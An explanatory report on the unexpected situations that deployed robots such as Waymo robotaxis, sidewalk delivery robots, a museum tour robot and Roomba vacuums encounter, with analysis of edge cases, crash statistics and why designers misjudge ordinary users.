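# Unexpected situations in deployed robots, why engineers miss them, and how to find them earlier

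## What is an unexpected situation, and why do robots meet so many?

Waymo, owned by Google's parent Alphabet, runs driverless taxis in several American cities. If a passenger gets out and leaves a door open, the car cannot drive off or close the door itself, so Waymo pays gig workers to come and shut it. Euronews reports in *Waymo turns to humans to close robotaxi doors to keep vehicles moving* (2026) that DoorDash delivery drivers in Atlanta get an alert when a nearby car has a door ajar. Gioino (2026) reports in *Some Waymo riders are so lazy that gig workers are getting paid* that one offer there paid $6.25 for taking the job and another $5 for finishing it. A Waymo spokesperson described the door problem as "not too common".

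Leaving a door open stops a machine that can cross a city by itself. *Deployed robots*, which work among people who did not build them and without their developers present, keep running into situations like this. Some vacuum floors or guide museum visitors, and others carry supplies through hospitals or food along pavements. Developers build and test them in *the lab*, but people use them in *the field*, where much happens that nobody in the lab allowed for.

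*Integrating Action Knowledge and LLMs for Task Planning and Situation Handling* (2023), a paper on robot planning, defines a "situation" as an unforeseen state of the world that may keep a robot from finishing a task in a way that normally works. But developers sometimes leave out less likely events on purpose, to save time and money, and count on people nearby to help, as Marron, Limonad and colleagues (2020) point out in *Expecting the Unexpected*. Waymo's engineers may never have thought of the open door, or they may have thought of it and left it out. The car is stuck either way, so "unexpected" here covers whatever the design makes no provision for.

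Counting unexpected situations requires a unit, and this report uses the *kind of situation*, a class of circumstances that calls for the same response from the robot. A door that a hurried commuter leaves open and a door that a child leaves open differ in many details, but they belong to the same kind because the car should respond the same way to both.

### Edge cases and training data

Many newer robots run on a *learned policy*, a program that turns sensor readings into actions and that engineers produce by training it on data. When such a robot fails in an odd situation, its makers tend to call the situation an *edge case*. In general engineering the term means a problem at some extreme, and in talk about self-driving cars it has come to mean "rare". *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, a 2026 essay by Phil Koopman that draws on about thirty years of work on self-driving car safety,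 proposes a better definition. An edge case is anything missing from the training data or under-represented in it, however common it is in the world. Ice cream trucks in winter qualify, but so do high-visibility vests if the engineers collected their data on routes that avoid construction zones. After an embarrassing incident, people typically argue about whether the situation was rare, when by Koopman's definition they should be asking how well the training data covered it.

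*A Machine Learning Perspective on Automated Driving Corner Cases* (Schmidt, Körner and Günnemann, 2025) points out that one published classification lists a traffic jam as an anomaly, even though BMW and Daimler have sold automated driving systems that operate only in traffic jams. The paper prefers the term "corner case" and defines it as a new observation for which P(x, y) ≈ 0, where x is what the sensor records, y is the correct label for it, and P is the probability distribution of the training data. The same traffic jam can therefore be a corner case for one car and routine for another.

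Koopman explains the gap with a scatter plot. Suppose each point stands for one stretch of driving, placed by how slippery the road was and how fast a car could sensibly go. The engineers collected data on dry days and wet days, so the points form two clusters, and a new point inside either cluster should cause no trouble. A road that is still damp after rain but has no puddles lies between the clusters, and the program may treat it as fully dry or fully wet, more or less arbitrarily. Damp roads might need an intermediate response, or they might form a separate cluster that nobody collected data on. A frozen or flooded road lies far from both clusters, and the training data offer no basis for any response to it.

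The usual advice for damp roads and ice is to collect more data. Koopman's third case, a dry road made slippery by spilled oil or sand, is harder to handle. Such roads are a legitimate part of the dry-weather driving that the dry cluster should represent, but they are so rare that the sample may not contain a single instance. He compares this with studying lottery payouts by looking at a million tickets. The sample will almost certainly lack the jackpot, the prize people care about most.

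A damp or frozen road that is missing from the data because nobody drove there in such weather is an example of *distribution shift*, where the mix of situations in use differs from the mix in training or testing. *A System-Level View on Out-of-Distribution Data in Robotics* (Sinha, Sharma and colleagues, 2022) describes another, a delivery drone whose vision model learned from daytime pictures and then has to fly at night. The patch of oil is a rare input and involves no shift. Sinha and colleagues note that even when the two mixes are identical, a model may do badly on rare inputs that a finite sample hardly covered. Making the lab more like the field would help with the damp road but do little about the oil.

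Koopman's account has a weakness. He holds that a self-driving car without an equipment defect that makes a mistake has, by definition, met an edge case. The objections he expects have some force, because the term used this way labels failures after they happen and cannot predict any. The formula of Schmidt and colleagues at least allows a check beforehand, although it covers only what the robot perceives and leaves out how it should behave. It also implies that a case stops being a corner case once examples of it enter the training data. But Koopman cites a *Wired* report of March 2026 about a school district that tried to help Waymo train its cars to stop for school buses, without success. If more examples do not fix the fault, a shortage of examples was probably not its only cause.

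Robots meet many unexpected situations because roads and homes have a *long tail* (some authors say "heavy tail"): many kinds of situation that are each rare but together occur often. In *WOD-E2E*, Xu, Lin and colleagues (2025) tried to measure this tail for driving at Waymo. They ran an automatic search over logs of 6,391,012 miles and found 6,888 miles that met their criteria for unusual scenes. Human reviewers then rejected about 70 percent of those, which left roughly 0.03 percent of the total, or one mile in about 3,000. The team sorted the scenes into eleven groups. Intersections, pedestrians and debris on the road made up the largest share, so a good part of the tail turns up in ordinary places. Two of the groups are a hand-picked selection and "others", which suggests that the tail is hard to sort into categories. The 0.03 percent figure may also be too low, because a search for known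 categories can easily miss an oddity that nobody thought to describe.

### Four sources

New objects are the easiest source to picture. Koopman has seen stop signs at naval air stations that tell drivers to give way to crossing jets, and such signs are probably not in a training set. Familiar objects can also cause problems. His own team found that an early perception system had trouble detecting people in bright yellow clothing, apparently because its developers hadn't trained it in rain or near construction sites. Popular Science's *The newest Roomba is finally smart enough to avoid pet poop* reports that iRobot, which makes the Roomba vacuum cleaner, designed a later model specifically to avoid pet waste after some customers had very messy results.

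Familiar things in a new combination are harder to prepare for. *Building Trustworthy Household Robots through Open-World Safety* (Tsai, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical robot that has to move a desk lamp. It has handled lamps and glassware before, but this time the lamp's cord runs through the handle of a glass pitcher near the edge of the table. The robot checks that its arm will not touch the pitcher, which satisfies its safety rule, but when it lifts the lamp, the cord drags the pitcher to the floor.

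Such a combination can also be one familiar event repeated many times. Waymo's cars could handle a traffic light that had lost power, and they crossed more than 7,000 dark signals on the day of a large outage in San Francisco. But at some dark signals, a car requests confirmation before it proceeds. The outage caused many cars to send these requests at about the same time, and Waymo acknowledged in a statement quoted by Gioino that the resulting backlog added to congestion on streets that were already disrupted.

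Some unexpected situations arise from ordinary human actions that never occur in the lab, such as leaving a taxi door open. *Walking with Robots* (2026), a study of robots in transit spaces, describes early observations of children who found they could play with a robot's sensors, which interfered with its movement. Engineers who want their test run to succeed have little reason to do that. A robot may also provoke the behaviour it then has to handle. *A Checklist for Deploying Robots in Public* (Liang, Babel and colleagues, 2026) mentions robots whose sudden stops startle passers-by into dodging out of the way.

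The last source is change after release. People will invent new objects after the engineers finish their work, and Marron and colleagues add that owners may not install the updates that deal with these objects, if there are any. A successful product also spreads to places its developers never studied. The robot changes too. For example, as a drone's motors wear, a learned model of how the drone responds to commands can become dangerously inaccurate.

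These sources overlap. A yellow raincoat, for example, may count as a new object or as a familiar coat in weather that the engineers avoided, and it matters little which.

### One stop sign

Koopman illustrates how quickly combinations multiply with a pedestrian, a pole and a stop sign, all of which any adequate training set contains.

In one version, the sign's pole is fixed in the ground and a person is resting a hand on it. The car should stop, wait for the person to let go and cross if they intend to, and then drive on. In the other version, the pole is loose and a road worker is holding it. The car should stop and stay stopped until the worker turns the sign to the side that reads "slow". The two camera images may be nearly identical. A car that confuses them either drives into a stretch of road that the worker has closed or waits at a permanent sign for it to turn.

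Several clues help to separate the two. The person may wear high-visibility clothing, and a construction zone may be in view. The pole may rest on the road instead of the verge, and it may or may not look like the kind used for permanent signs. A detailed map may show a sign at that spot. Each clue can mislead. The construction zone might be around the corner, the map might be wrong or missing, and a worker in a bright vest might lean on a permanent sign during a break.

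If each of these five clues is either present or absent, there are 2⁵ = 32 arrangements of one person, one pole and one sign. Ten more yes-or-no circumstances would bring the number to 32,768. Koopman also describes other signs, including a stop sign printed on a pupil's T-shirt at the corner. A crossing guard's paddle counts only when the guard holds it out, and the sign on a school bus counts only when it is extended.

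The numbers are even larger for images. *Deep Nets* (2018), a paper on computer vision, considers pictures of a single object that vary in 13 respects, such as camera position, lighting and texture. If each can take 1,000 values, there are 10³⁹ possible pictures.

Such figures overstate the problem in one way, because most of those pictures call for the same response. The 32 arrangements of the stop sign contain only two kinds of situation, and a car that had learned to tell a loose pole from a fixed one would get many arrangements right at once. The forum post *What's Hard About Long Tails?* is more pessimistic, arguing that rare problems are qualitatively different, so fixing one does nothing for the rest. That seems too strong for the pole but about right for the T-shirt, since knowing about poles doesn't help with a printed sign. The hard part is knowing, before the robot makes a mistake,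 which details separate one kind of situation from another.

People also face new combinations, and they often notice that something is off before they know what it is. Koopman once saw a person at the roadside and a dog in the middle of the road, and slowed down because the scene felt wrong. The dog was standing on its hind legs, straining against a leash that he could not see and had been about to drive through. He warns that machine learning tends to be overconfident in such situations, which matters a great deal if the robot is supposed to recognise when it needs remote help from a human.

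### Why robots are more exposed than most software

Most software can restrict what it accepts. A booking site, for example, shows a calendar and refuses the 31st of February. Engineers have often built robot planners on a similar "closed-world assumption", which treats anything the program does not list as nonexistent. But robots in the real world meet things that are not on the list, and *Robot Task Planning and Situation Handling in Open Worlds* (2022) concludes that planners of this type cope poorly with unforeseen situations. The problem therefore affects robots that follow hand-written rules as well as those that use machine learning, because the rules have gaps. Operators can narrow the range of situations by keeping a self-driving car to certain districts, road types and weather, but they cannot control what people will do there.

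Many of those people are *bystanders*, who share a space with a robot without having decided to use it. Liang and colleagues stress that public places admit almost anyone and are largely outside the developers' control. A passer-by may meet the robot once, for a few seconds, without intending to interact with it, so no manual or training session will reach them. *Walking with Robots* describes a recurring observation that people clear a path for robots and adapt to their movements, even though designers present many of these robots as fully autonomous. This help can make a robot look more capable than it is until someone does not step aside.

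A robot's mistakes also have physical consequences. An app that cannot finish a task can show an error message and return to its starting screen. Tsai and colleagues write that the physical world has no such reset, and that a robot that abandons a job halfway may still be holding a full container. Stopping, the standard response to uncertainty, can therefore itself be hazardous.

For most of the history of machines, a human operator dealt with unexpected situations. Koopman and Widen (2024), in *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles*, argue that industry safety standards still assume a human supervises the vehicle and concentrate on hazards that someone has specifically identified, but that driving without a human in an open world greatly widens the range of safety concerns. In the harmless case of the open taxi door, a driver would have turned round and pulled it shut, and no engineer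 would have heard about it.

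## What have deployed robots met that their makers did not expect?

Most surprises in the field leave no record, or only a video posted by a passer-by. But a museum of archaeology in Lincoln, England, has a log of failures by its tour guide, a wheeled robot called Lindsey. Del Duchetto, Kucukyilmaz and Hanheide report in *In-the-Wild Failures in a Long-Term HRI Deployment* that Lindsey has worked autonomously for more than 446 days since 2018 and covered more than 1,300 kilometres. Between January 2019 and October 2022, the team logged 11,325 failures, or roughly 25 for each day of operation.

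Visitors start a tour themselves, and Lindsey leads them from exhibit to exhibit and explains each one. The visitors are *naive users*, people who use a robot without knowing how it works or what its makers designed it to do. The developers programmed Lindsey to ask them for help with most kinds of trouble. The table gives the number of failures of each type, the share in which visitors helped, and the share in which their help solved the problem.

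| What happened | Times | Visitors helped | Help worked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone pressed the emergency button | 340 | 49% | 49% |
| The bumper registered a collision | 3,525 | 91% | 91% |
| The robot found no way past nearby obstacles | 1,631 | 67% | 43% |
| The robot lost track of its position | 121 | 32% | 6% |
| The robot was in an area that staff had closed to it | 44 | 34% | 0% |
| Visitors walked away | 470 | no request | no request |
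| Visitors stopped the interaction | 5,194 | no request | no request |

After a collision, the software blocks the motors and Lindsey asks for a slight push, which releases them. Visitors nearly always gave one. The emergency button cuts power to the motors until somebody releases it by hand, and fewer than half of the requests to release it succeeded. The paper pools the two types of request and reports that people helped in more than 85 percent of cases, which hides this difference. It suggests visitors help more when the task is simple, but releasing a button is hardly more work than giving a push. Some visitors may have been reluctant to touch an emergency control. Lindsey also asks for help only when it next tries to drive, and by then the person who pressed the button may be in another room.

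Closed areas caused worse problems. Staff can bar Lindsey from part of the gallery at any time, for example when a teacher does not want the robot to distract a class. The order takes effect at once, so if Lindsey is already inside the area, it stops and asks the people around it to fetch a member of staff. Visitors tried to help in 15 of the 44 cases, and in all of them the robot was still inside when its task ended. If staff had closed the area for a school group, the robot was left standing among the children it was supposed to avoid.

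The two largest groups of departures, 5,664 cases, make up half the log. The paper classes them as failures because a robot can work perfectly in the technical sense and still bore or confuse people. But a visitor who has seen two exhibits and wants lunch is behaving like any other museum visitor. The tour was designed on the assumption that visitors would finish it. At certain points Lindsey asks visitors whether to go on, and if nobody answers within a minute, it treats them as having left. Most visitors who stopped early told the robot that they wanted to stop. The paper does not report how many tours were started, so readers cannot tell whether 5,664 early endings is a lot.

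Excluding the departures, there are still about 13 failures per day of operation. The entries record only what the robot could detect, so they often leave out useful details. The log records a bumper press both when a child shoves the robot to see what happens and when a tourist backs into it with a rucksack. It has no entry if a visitor misunderstood the robot and followed it in bewilderment to the end of the tour.

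### In homes, a hospital and a hotel

A basic robot vacuum treats what lies on the floor as either dirt to collect or an obstacle to bump into. Dog feces are neither, and a robot that drives through them spreads them over the rest of its route. According to Popular Science, one such case went viral in 2016. iRobot spent years developing a feature to avoid pet waste and released it in the Roomba j7+ in 2021. Staff made model feces out of Play-Doh to train the camera software, and Colin Angle, then the company's chief executive, said they made "many, many thousands". The company promised to replace any j7+ that failed to avoid pet waste, though the software recognises only solid waste.

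This situation is common, and any puppy owner could have described it to the engineers, yet at least five years passed between a notorious failure and a product that came with a guarantee. The same model also photographs other unfamiliar obstacles and prompts the owner to choose whether it should carry on or change course. By including this feature, iRobot conceded that it could not make Play-Doh models of every object the robot might meet.

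Owners had been solving some of the vacuum's problems themselves. *Service Robots in the Domestic Environment* (Forlizzi and DiSalvo, 2006) examined how households used the Roomba and concluded that homes and robots have to adapt to each other. *My Roomba Is Rambo* (Sung and colleagues, 2007) reports interviews with devoted owners, some of whom had rearranged their homes to suit the machine. *Living with a Vacuum Cleaning Robot* (Fink and colleagues, 2013) describes a six-month study of nine households that looked at whether the robot became a lasting part of their routines. Manufacturers can easily miss such adaptation. If the owner picks up the cables and lifts the chairs before each run, the robot finishes its job and appears from its record to cope well with cables and chairs.

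Staff in a workplace may have less patience. Mutlu and Forlizzi (2008), in *Robots in Organizations*, observed an autonomous delivery robot in a hospital and found that its reception depended heavily on the ward. Post-partum units worked it into their routine and social life. On medical units, where patients were sicker and the corridors busier, staff had little tolerance for interruptions, clutter blocked the robot's path, and people came to resent the same robot. Its design assumed that deliveries would be alike on every ward, but a nurse in the middle of something urgent sees it as one more machine that needs attention. A trial on a post-partum ward alone would have made the robot look like a success.

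Snoring, which is even more ordinary, caused a similar problem at a Japanese hotel. The Wall Street Journal reported in January 2019 that the robotic assistant in a guest's room kept waking him because it mistook his snoring for speech and asked him to repeat his request. Its makers had presumably thought about guests who talk to it and guests who keep quiet, but not about guests who make noise in their sleep, even though a hotel room has a sleeping guest almost every night.

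### On the pavement

On 22 March 2026, a Serve Robotics food delivery robot drove through the glass wall of a bus shelter in Chicago. Nobody was hurt, but footage of the robot shaking off shards of glass spread quickly, according to 404 Media's *Delivery Robot Drives Through Bus Stop Shelter, Shattering Glass Everywhere*. Two days later, a robot from a competitor, Coco Robotics, crashed into another shelter a few miles away.

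Serve's robots carry several kinds of sensor so that if one misses an obstacle, the others should detect it. Its chief executive, Ali Kashani, says that three sensors failed at once, which he considers unusual. GRASP Lab's *Delivery robots still learning from ‘edge cases,’ scientists say* (2026) also quotes Vijay Kumar, dean of engineering at the University of Pennsylvania, who suspects the light and the season. In winter, dirt and snow make the glass of a shelter easy to detect, and then a rainstorm washes it clean. If he is right, the three failures were hardly a coincidence, because several kinds of sensor can miss clean glass. Backups help when sensors fail for different reasons. Malakhi Hopkins, a doctoral student in Kumar's laboratory, is working on an ultrasonic sensor to detect glass, because sound does not pass through it. The Uber Eats delivery robots in Philadelphia already have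 ultrasonic sensors, along with cameras and laser scanners (The Inquirer, 2026).

Coco says its robot crashed after dull light made the glass hard for the sensors to detect and a remote operator then decided to steer around a post by going through the bus shelter. An operator who sees the street only through the robot's sensors may be no better able than the robot to notice clean glass. According to city agencies cited by Government Technology, both robots first touched the glass from inside the shelter. They had apparently entered it as if it were ordinary pavement and hit the glass on the way out.

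Serve has since programmed its robots to slow down near bus shelters, and Coco has told its operators never to drive through one, even when the way looks clear. These fixes are sensible but cover only bus shelters. A clean glass door or a glass barrier outside a café might need its own fix unless the sensors improve.

Sometimes the robots obstruct one another. At the end of August 2026, several Coco robots leaving their station in Chicago rerouted at the same time and clustered together, blocking the pavement. In a statement to ABC7 Los Angeles, the company blamed a "sidewalk deployment error" (*Delivery robots clog up Chicago sidewalk after 'deployment error'*, 2026). Rerouting is a reasonable response for one robot with a blocked path. The trouble came from many machines responding the same way at once, as it did when Waymo's cars met dark traffic lights in San Francisco.

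### Children, vandals and objectors

A robot that stops for anyone in its way is fun for children because they can control it by standing in front of it. Brščić and colleagues (*Escaping from Children's Abuse of Social Robots*, 2015) observed children in a Japanese shopping mall who persistently blocked a robot's path. Some insulted it, and a few kicked or punched it.

To the robot's sensors, a child blocking the way may look much like a shopper who has stopped to check a phone. Waiting works with the shopper, but the child is playing at making the robot wait. This report treats these as two kinds of situation, and the robot's designers had provided only for the shopper. Brščić and colleagues combined a statistical model of when abuse tends to occur with a simulation of how pedestrians move, so that the robot could leave before a child started. Their method treats play as a normal part of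 the environment that the robot can predict and avoid, like other traffic. Abuse became less frequent in the mall.

Adults obstruct robots too, although delivery robots are designed on the assumption that bystanders will be indifferent or helpful. 404 Media reports that activists in Los Angeles film Serve's robots after passers-by have knocked them over. *Attacks, tip-overs and traffic incidents reported…*, an article by Myers, summarises a November 2026 Fox News report on people kicking or tipping over robots in Philadelphia, Los Angeles and elsewhere. Some of these attacks led to arrests. Neither account gives rates, so it is unclear from them how often this happens. Some of the people responsible are probably drunk or showing off, while others probably object to having the robots there at all. By the time of the Serve crash, more than 3,600 Chicago residents had signed a petition against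 the robots, and in one district 83 percent of those who answered an alderman's poll "strongly disagreed" with allowing them in.

Public authorities sometimes try to change bystanders' behavior instead. In June 2026 the police of Paradise Valley, Arizona, published advice on how to act around Dot, DoorDash's delivery robot. The notice from Paradise Valley PD (2026) tells residents to give Dot space, not to tamper with or obstruct it, and to "yield and share pathways responsibly". It also describes Dot as yielding to pedestrians. If a resident and a robot meet on a narrow path and both yield, each will wait for the other. The advice also reaches only people who read police notices.

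### Fireworks and police operations

More than 100,000 people went to the San Francisco waterfront for the fireworks on 4 July 2026. To prepare, Waymo sent an employee to the city's emergency operations centre, agreed to restrict where passengers could order cars, and had a team ready to take manual control of stuck vehicles. The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches*, reprinted from The New York Times, describes what followed.

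Reports of stalled Waymos reached the centre more than two hours before the show began. Cars ran out of battery in the gridlock, which also kept tow trucks from reaching them. As the crowds tried to go home after the show, driverless cars blocked intersections, and some drivers sat behind them for more than three hours. Waymo's plan for a stuck car depended on somebody being able to reach it or move it, which is possible on almost any other evening. The company says that several factors caused the trouble and accepts that its cars "contributed to congestion" in one neighbourhood.

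At least two cars also drove over exploding fireworks, and one of them caught fire. Rose Peterson was in the other. Her car had stopped at an intersection when a man ran into the road, put a firework on the ground, lit it and ran off. The car then drove forward over it as it exploded. Someone watching the man on the Fourth of July would have known that the object was a firework. Waymo's software may have treated it as debris small enough to drive over, which would explain why the car moved forward, but how the software reasoned is not public.

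Matthew Raifman, who heads research on driverless cars and policy at Berkeley, told the newspaper that a marathon or festival with tens of thousands of people is a normal weekend in a city. He considers Waymo's failures foreseeable and says some of these events are edge cases for autonomous vehicles but not for transportation in general.

Waymo replies that the rate of edge cases is falling as it expands. That may be true, but San Francisco may still see more mishaps. The fleet grew from about 700 cars in early 2025 to nearly 4,000, so even if each car had half as many mishaps as before, the total would be almost three times as high. Cars also get in each other's way more when there are more of them, and at a big event they all encounter the same crowd at once.

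Police operations cause trouble for much smaller robots. On 15 June 2026, police in Chandler, Arizona, were responding to a possible weapons incident when Dot, DoorDash's delivery robot, drove up to the scene. *Food Delivery Robot Caught in the Middle of Arizona SWAT Situation* reports that officers told it to turn around, but it kept driving towards their perimeter. No operator was nearby, so the police had to call DoorDash. According to Geo News (2026), a technician took the robot away in a truck.

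DoorDash defended its robot in a statement that Moritz quotes on the legal website FindLaw, saying it had "behaved as designed" by stopping and waiting safely. That defense covers only what Dot did once it was inside, not how it got there. The design also falls short because, although stopping keeps a robot from running into anyone, during an armed operation it leaves the robot where the police don't want it. A person making the delivery would have understood a shouted order, and would probably have turned back on seeing the officers.

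In 2022, a Serve robot drove under police tape in Los Angeles while officers were investigating a reported school shooting, which turned out to be a hoax. In April 2026, two delivery robots stopped beside a police and medical emergency in Hollywood. According to Futurism's description of the video, one backed out after half a minute, while the other stayed less than a foot away for about three minutes, until the patient left on a stretcher. A bystander said he would have been arrested for going that close.

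In a letter of 8 July 2026, Jonathan Morrison, head of the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the American road safety regulator, wrote that the agency had found "a clear pattern" of driverless cars interfering with police, firefighters and paramedics. Emergency scenes happen in different places, but every large city has them every day. Morrison made the same point, writing that such scenes "are not rare or extreme 'edge cases'".

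### What the crash totals count

Videos of incidents like these cannot show how often they happen, because people film the robot that smashes a bus shelter and ignore the many that roll past it. Jonathan Adkins, chief executive of the Governors Highway Safety Association, wants people to judge driverless cars by data from millions of miles and "not by overreactions caused by a single viral video", as Smart Cities Dive quotes him. Serve told CBS News that its robots had completed hundreds of thousands of deliveries since 2025 without a serious incident (*Delivery robot goes viral after crashing into West Town bus shelter*).

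Much better figures exist for robotaxis. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by American insurers, compared Waymo's crashes with those of human drivers in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin from 2021 to 2024. The comparison was difficult mainly because driverless car companies had to report even trivial contacts, while human drivers leave about half of all crashes unreported. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, therefore read the description of each incident and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police. Only 22 percent of the 736 incidents, which came from all companies, met that standard, and 64 of those involved a Waymo without a human driver.

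Over about 50 million miles, this gives Waymo's cars 1.28 crashes per million miles, 68 percent below the 4.06 for human drivers in the same areas (95 percent confidence interval: 60 to 75 percent). Waymo's cars ran into the back of another vehicle 91 percent less often and had 81 percent fewer crashes with injuries. The reduction in crashes ranged from 76 percent in Phoenix to 35 percent in San Francisco. In Austin, Waymo's rate was slightly higher than the human one, but it was based on only two crashes.

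In its own comparison, which covers 220.6 million driverless miles to March 2026, Waymo reports 82 percent fewer crashes with injuries than human drivers would have had over the same distance, 94 percent fewer with serious injuries or deaths, and 93 percent fewer injuries to pedestrians. Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) reports an update to the end of June, which extends the distance to 271 million miles with almost the same results.

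Both comparisons find Waymo's cars safer than human drivers, but they use quite different benchmarks for human driving. In San Francisco, Teoh and colleagues, the insurers' researchers, count 1.27 injury crashes per million miles of human driving, and Waymo counts 7.25. Waymo adds an estimate for injuries that people do not report, and gives more weight to the parts of the city where its cars drive most, which tend to be busier and more dangerous. Teoh and colleagues use police reports from the whole urban area without these adjustments. Waymo's choices are defensible, but the size of its cars' advantage depends a good deal on the benchmark.

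Injury figures also make a car look safer when nobody is in it. Teoh and colleagues found no occupants in 31 of the 64 Waymos. Of the crashes with empty cars, 81 percent caused only property damage, compared with 55 percent when someone was on board. In newer data from California, nearly half of Waymo's miles carry no passenger (Hubbard, 2026, *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*). Putting fewer people at risk is a real benefit, but it doesn't show how well the car drives.

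The insurers' study can show very little about deaths. Waymo had none in its 50 million miles, but human drivers would be expected to have only about one fatal crash over that distance at the rate in the same data, so zero could easily be luck. Teoh and colleagues themselves warn that a lower crash rate than humans does not make a deployment "safe". Because the human average includes drunk and distracted drivers, it fairly represents actual driving but is a modest standard for a machine.

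The totals are a fairly good answer to Adkins's question. In the places where Waymo drives, its cars very probably crash less than people do. But most of the incidents in this section were not crashes. A car that blocks an intersection for two hours doesn't raise the crash rate, even if an ambulance is waiting behind it. Engadget's *Robotaxis aren't always a smooth ride* mentions more than 100 robotaxis that stopped in the road in Wuhan, China, because of a system malfunction, and they may not have hit anything either. The article also cites a TechCrunch investigation into dozens of injuries among people who test cars for Waymo and Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company. Many of them suffered sprains and whiplash when the car braked suddenly. Crash rates for driverless operation leave out these injuries because a human was in the driver's seat.

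Koopman, quoted by Infobae, complains that aggregate safety figures can serve as public relations and play down edge cases, traffic jams and minor incidents. That is a little harsh on Waymo, the only robotaxi company that publishes the mileage needed to calculate an incident rate. For delivery robots, the public has to rely on what the companies choose to call serious. Serve reports no serious incidents, while the organiser of the Chicago petition told CBS News that he had received hundreds of incident reports. Both can be true, since a company may not consider an incident serious even if its robot forced a wheelchair user off the pavement.

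An average also changes slowly when the robot meets something new. In May 2026 Elliot Slade and his fiancée were riding in a Waymo on a highway near San Francisco when it entered a construction zone. According to The Star, the car swerved through the traffic cones, sped up to highway speed in the closed lane and wove past a truck and workers while police officers shouted at it to stop. Slade pressed the support button, but nobody answered until the car had left the highway by itself. Waymo later recalled the software on some of its cars and temporarily took its whole fleet off freeways. *Data*, an Arizona newspaper article on Waymo's record in Phoenix, reports that the company suspended freeway service there too, although federal data showed no Waymo crash in the city connected with freeway construction. Both safety comparisons exclude freeways, so if Slade's car had hit the truck, the crash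 would probably not have counted in either.

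## Why do developers fail to foresee what ordinary users do?

Many of these failures happened when people did something ordinary, such as snoring, leaving a taxi in a hurry or giving up on a museum tour. Engineers do these things too, so ignorance of human habits is unlikely to explain why their designs didn't account for them. There are several other explanations, some based on months of watching engineers at work and others on little more than the considered opinion of people who have built robots professionally.

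### The user in the engineer's head

In her chapter of Bijker and Law's *Shaping Technology/Building Society* (1992), the French sociologist of technology Madeleine Akrich argues that every device presupposes a certain user, because designers imagine people with particular skills, motives and tastes and build these expectations into it. She calls the result a *script* because, like a film script, it sets out who should do what. A simple example is a two-handled Angolan hoe, which suits women who carry a child on their back. Similarly, a robotaxi's script includes a passenger who shuts the door.

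Akrich followed a solar lighting kit, made up of a panel, a battery and a lamp, that a French government agency promoted for use in poorer countries. To keep people from damaging it, the designers chose non-standard plugs and sealed batteries. They also left out a separate switch, which would have given people a way into the circuit, and kept the wires short because longer ones waste power. Each decision was reasonable, but in African homes the only switch was on the lamp, usually out of reach, and the wires did not suit rooms of different sizes. Shops outside the capital did not stock the right tubes, and the contractor forbade owners to call a local electrician. Akrich concludes that the kit "would tolerate only a docile user". It also had to please its buyers, the agency and the governments that received it, who would not be living with it. The same is largely true of a hospital robot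 if managers choose it and nurses have to work around it.

Designers often imagine users as people like themselves, a habit Akrich calls the *I-methodology*. *Configuring the User as Everybody* (Oudshoorn, Rommes and Stienstra, 2004) describes this habit in the design of electronic communication networks. According to the blog post *I-methodology and user participation*, the researchers interviewed the designers of Dutch "digital cities", free internet access points for local communities, and found that the designers treated themselves as representative of the users. The designers meant to serve everybody, but the paper argues that such practices favour male users. The same habit may explain why engineers overlooked the snoring hotel guest, since they are awake when they try out a bedside voice assistant on themselves.

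*Of robots and humans* (Fischer, Östlund and Peine, 2020) describes robot engineers who pictured users as outsiders with little technical competence, for whom specialists could speak, rather than as copies of themselves. One of the researchers made 19 visits over six months to two laboratories at a European institute of technology. In one of them, engineers were clearing frying pans, toys and toilet rolls out of a former mock living room. Asked why, an engineer replied, "This place is about technology, not about the use." One engineer had programmed a care-home robot to play hiking songs on the word of therapists who thought the residents would like them.

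The engineers also tended to bring up users only after deciding what to build. One engineer joked about writing a paper on a robot that unrolls toilet paper, then answered "Well, elderly care" when a colleague objected that it would have no user.

Engineers who imagine the user as a helpless outsider have a different blind spot from those who imagine themselves as the user. Engineers who expect helplessness guard against clumsiness but overlook ingenuity, such as that of the children who discovered that they could hold a robot in place by standing in front of it.

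It is well documented that engineers work from such pictures, but harder to show that the pictures cause failures in the field, because Fischer and colleagues did not track the robots after deployment. The closest evidence of a direct link is a 2010 study by Neven, which they cite. It found that stereotypes about old age influenced the design of a companion robot for older people more than what the designers had learned from test users. If that is typical, a user test may achieve little, since designers can have the right information and still prefer the picture.

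### Handling the robot with care

Developers also learn how to behave around their robot. After a few months with a talking robot, an engineer might speak in short sentences, pause until it has finished listening and stay away from the window where the light interferes with its camera. These habits improve the robot's results, though they don't feel like helping. A newcomer who hasn't learned them will interrupt the robot, mumble and stand in front of the window.

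The evidence that developers avoid awkward actions without noticing is indirect. In *Rodney Brooks’ Three Laws of Robotics*, Brooks, who co-founded iRobot, writes that graduate students will do anything to "nurse the robot through the demonstration", but those students know that they are helping. Fischer and colleagues cite a more relevant 1991 study by Woolgar, who found that the makers of a microcomputer had organised its usability trials so that users would behave "correctly", meaning as the designers expected, although such trials are supposed to find out what users do. The explanation is still only plausible, but somebody could test it by filming developers and strangers with the same robot and comparing what they do.

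### What a robot's looks suggest

The misunderstanding can also start with the user. Brooks's first law is that a robot's appearance "makes a promise about what it can do and how smart it is". He argues that people will not accept a robot that does less than its appearance suggests. The Roomba, a flat disc with a handle, looks like something to pick up and use for cleaning floors, and people don't expect it to climb stairs or wash windows. The Packbot, a remote-controlled military robot from the same company, has tracks like a small tank, and in 2011 it climbed rubble-covered stairs in the wrecked reactor buildings at Fukushima.

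Problems arise when a robot's appearance suggests that it can do more than it can. Suppose a care home has a humanoid robot that stands upright and has two arms. After a lifetime among people, an unsteady resident will assume that she can hold on to an arm, and she is unlikely to ask first. If the designers never allowed for a person's weight on the arm, the robot may walk off or fall over with her. Brooks's slides for the talk *Getting Robots Deployed at Scale; Robot Demo Videos are Not Sufficient* (2025) include letting other people brace against you in a list of things that living humans do and that are "outside of current thinking" about humanoids.

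A robot's face also raises expectations. One laboratory that Fischer and colleagues visited was developing a talking robot head to help detect Alzheimer's disease, and an engineer there mentioned the idea of making it look like a doctor "to create authority". A patient who accepts that authority may well ask the head about her chest pain, which would surprise the engineers even though their choice of face prompted the question. Confident movement may raise expectations too. The police officers in Chandler who told a delivery robot to turn around perhaps assumed that a machine able to find its own way could also obey an order.

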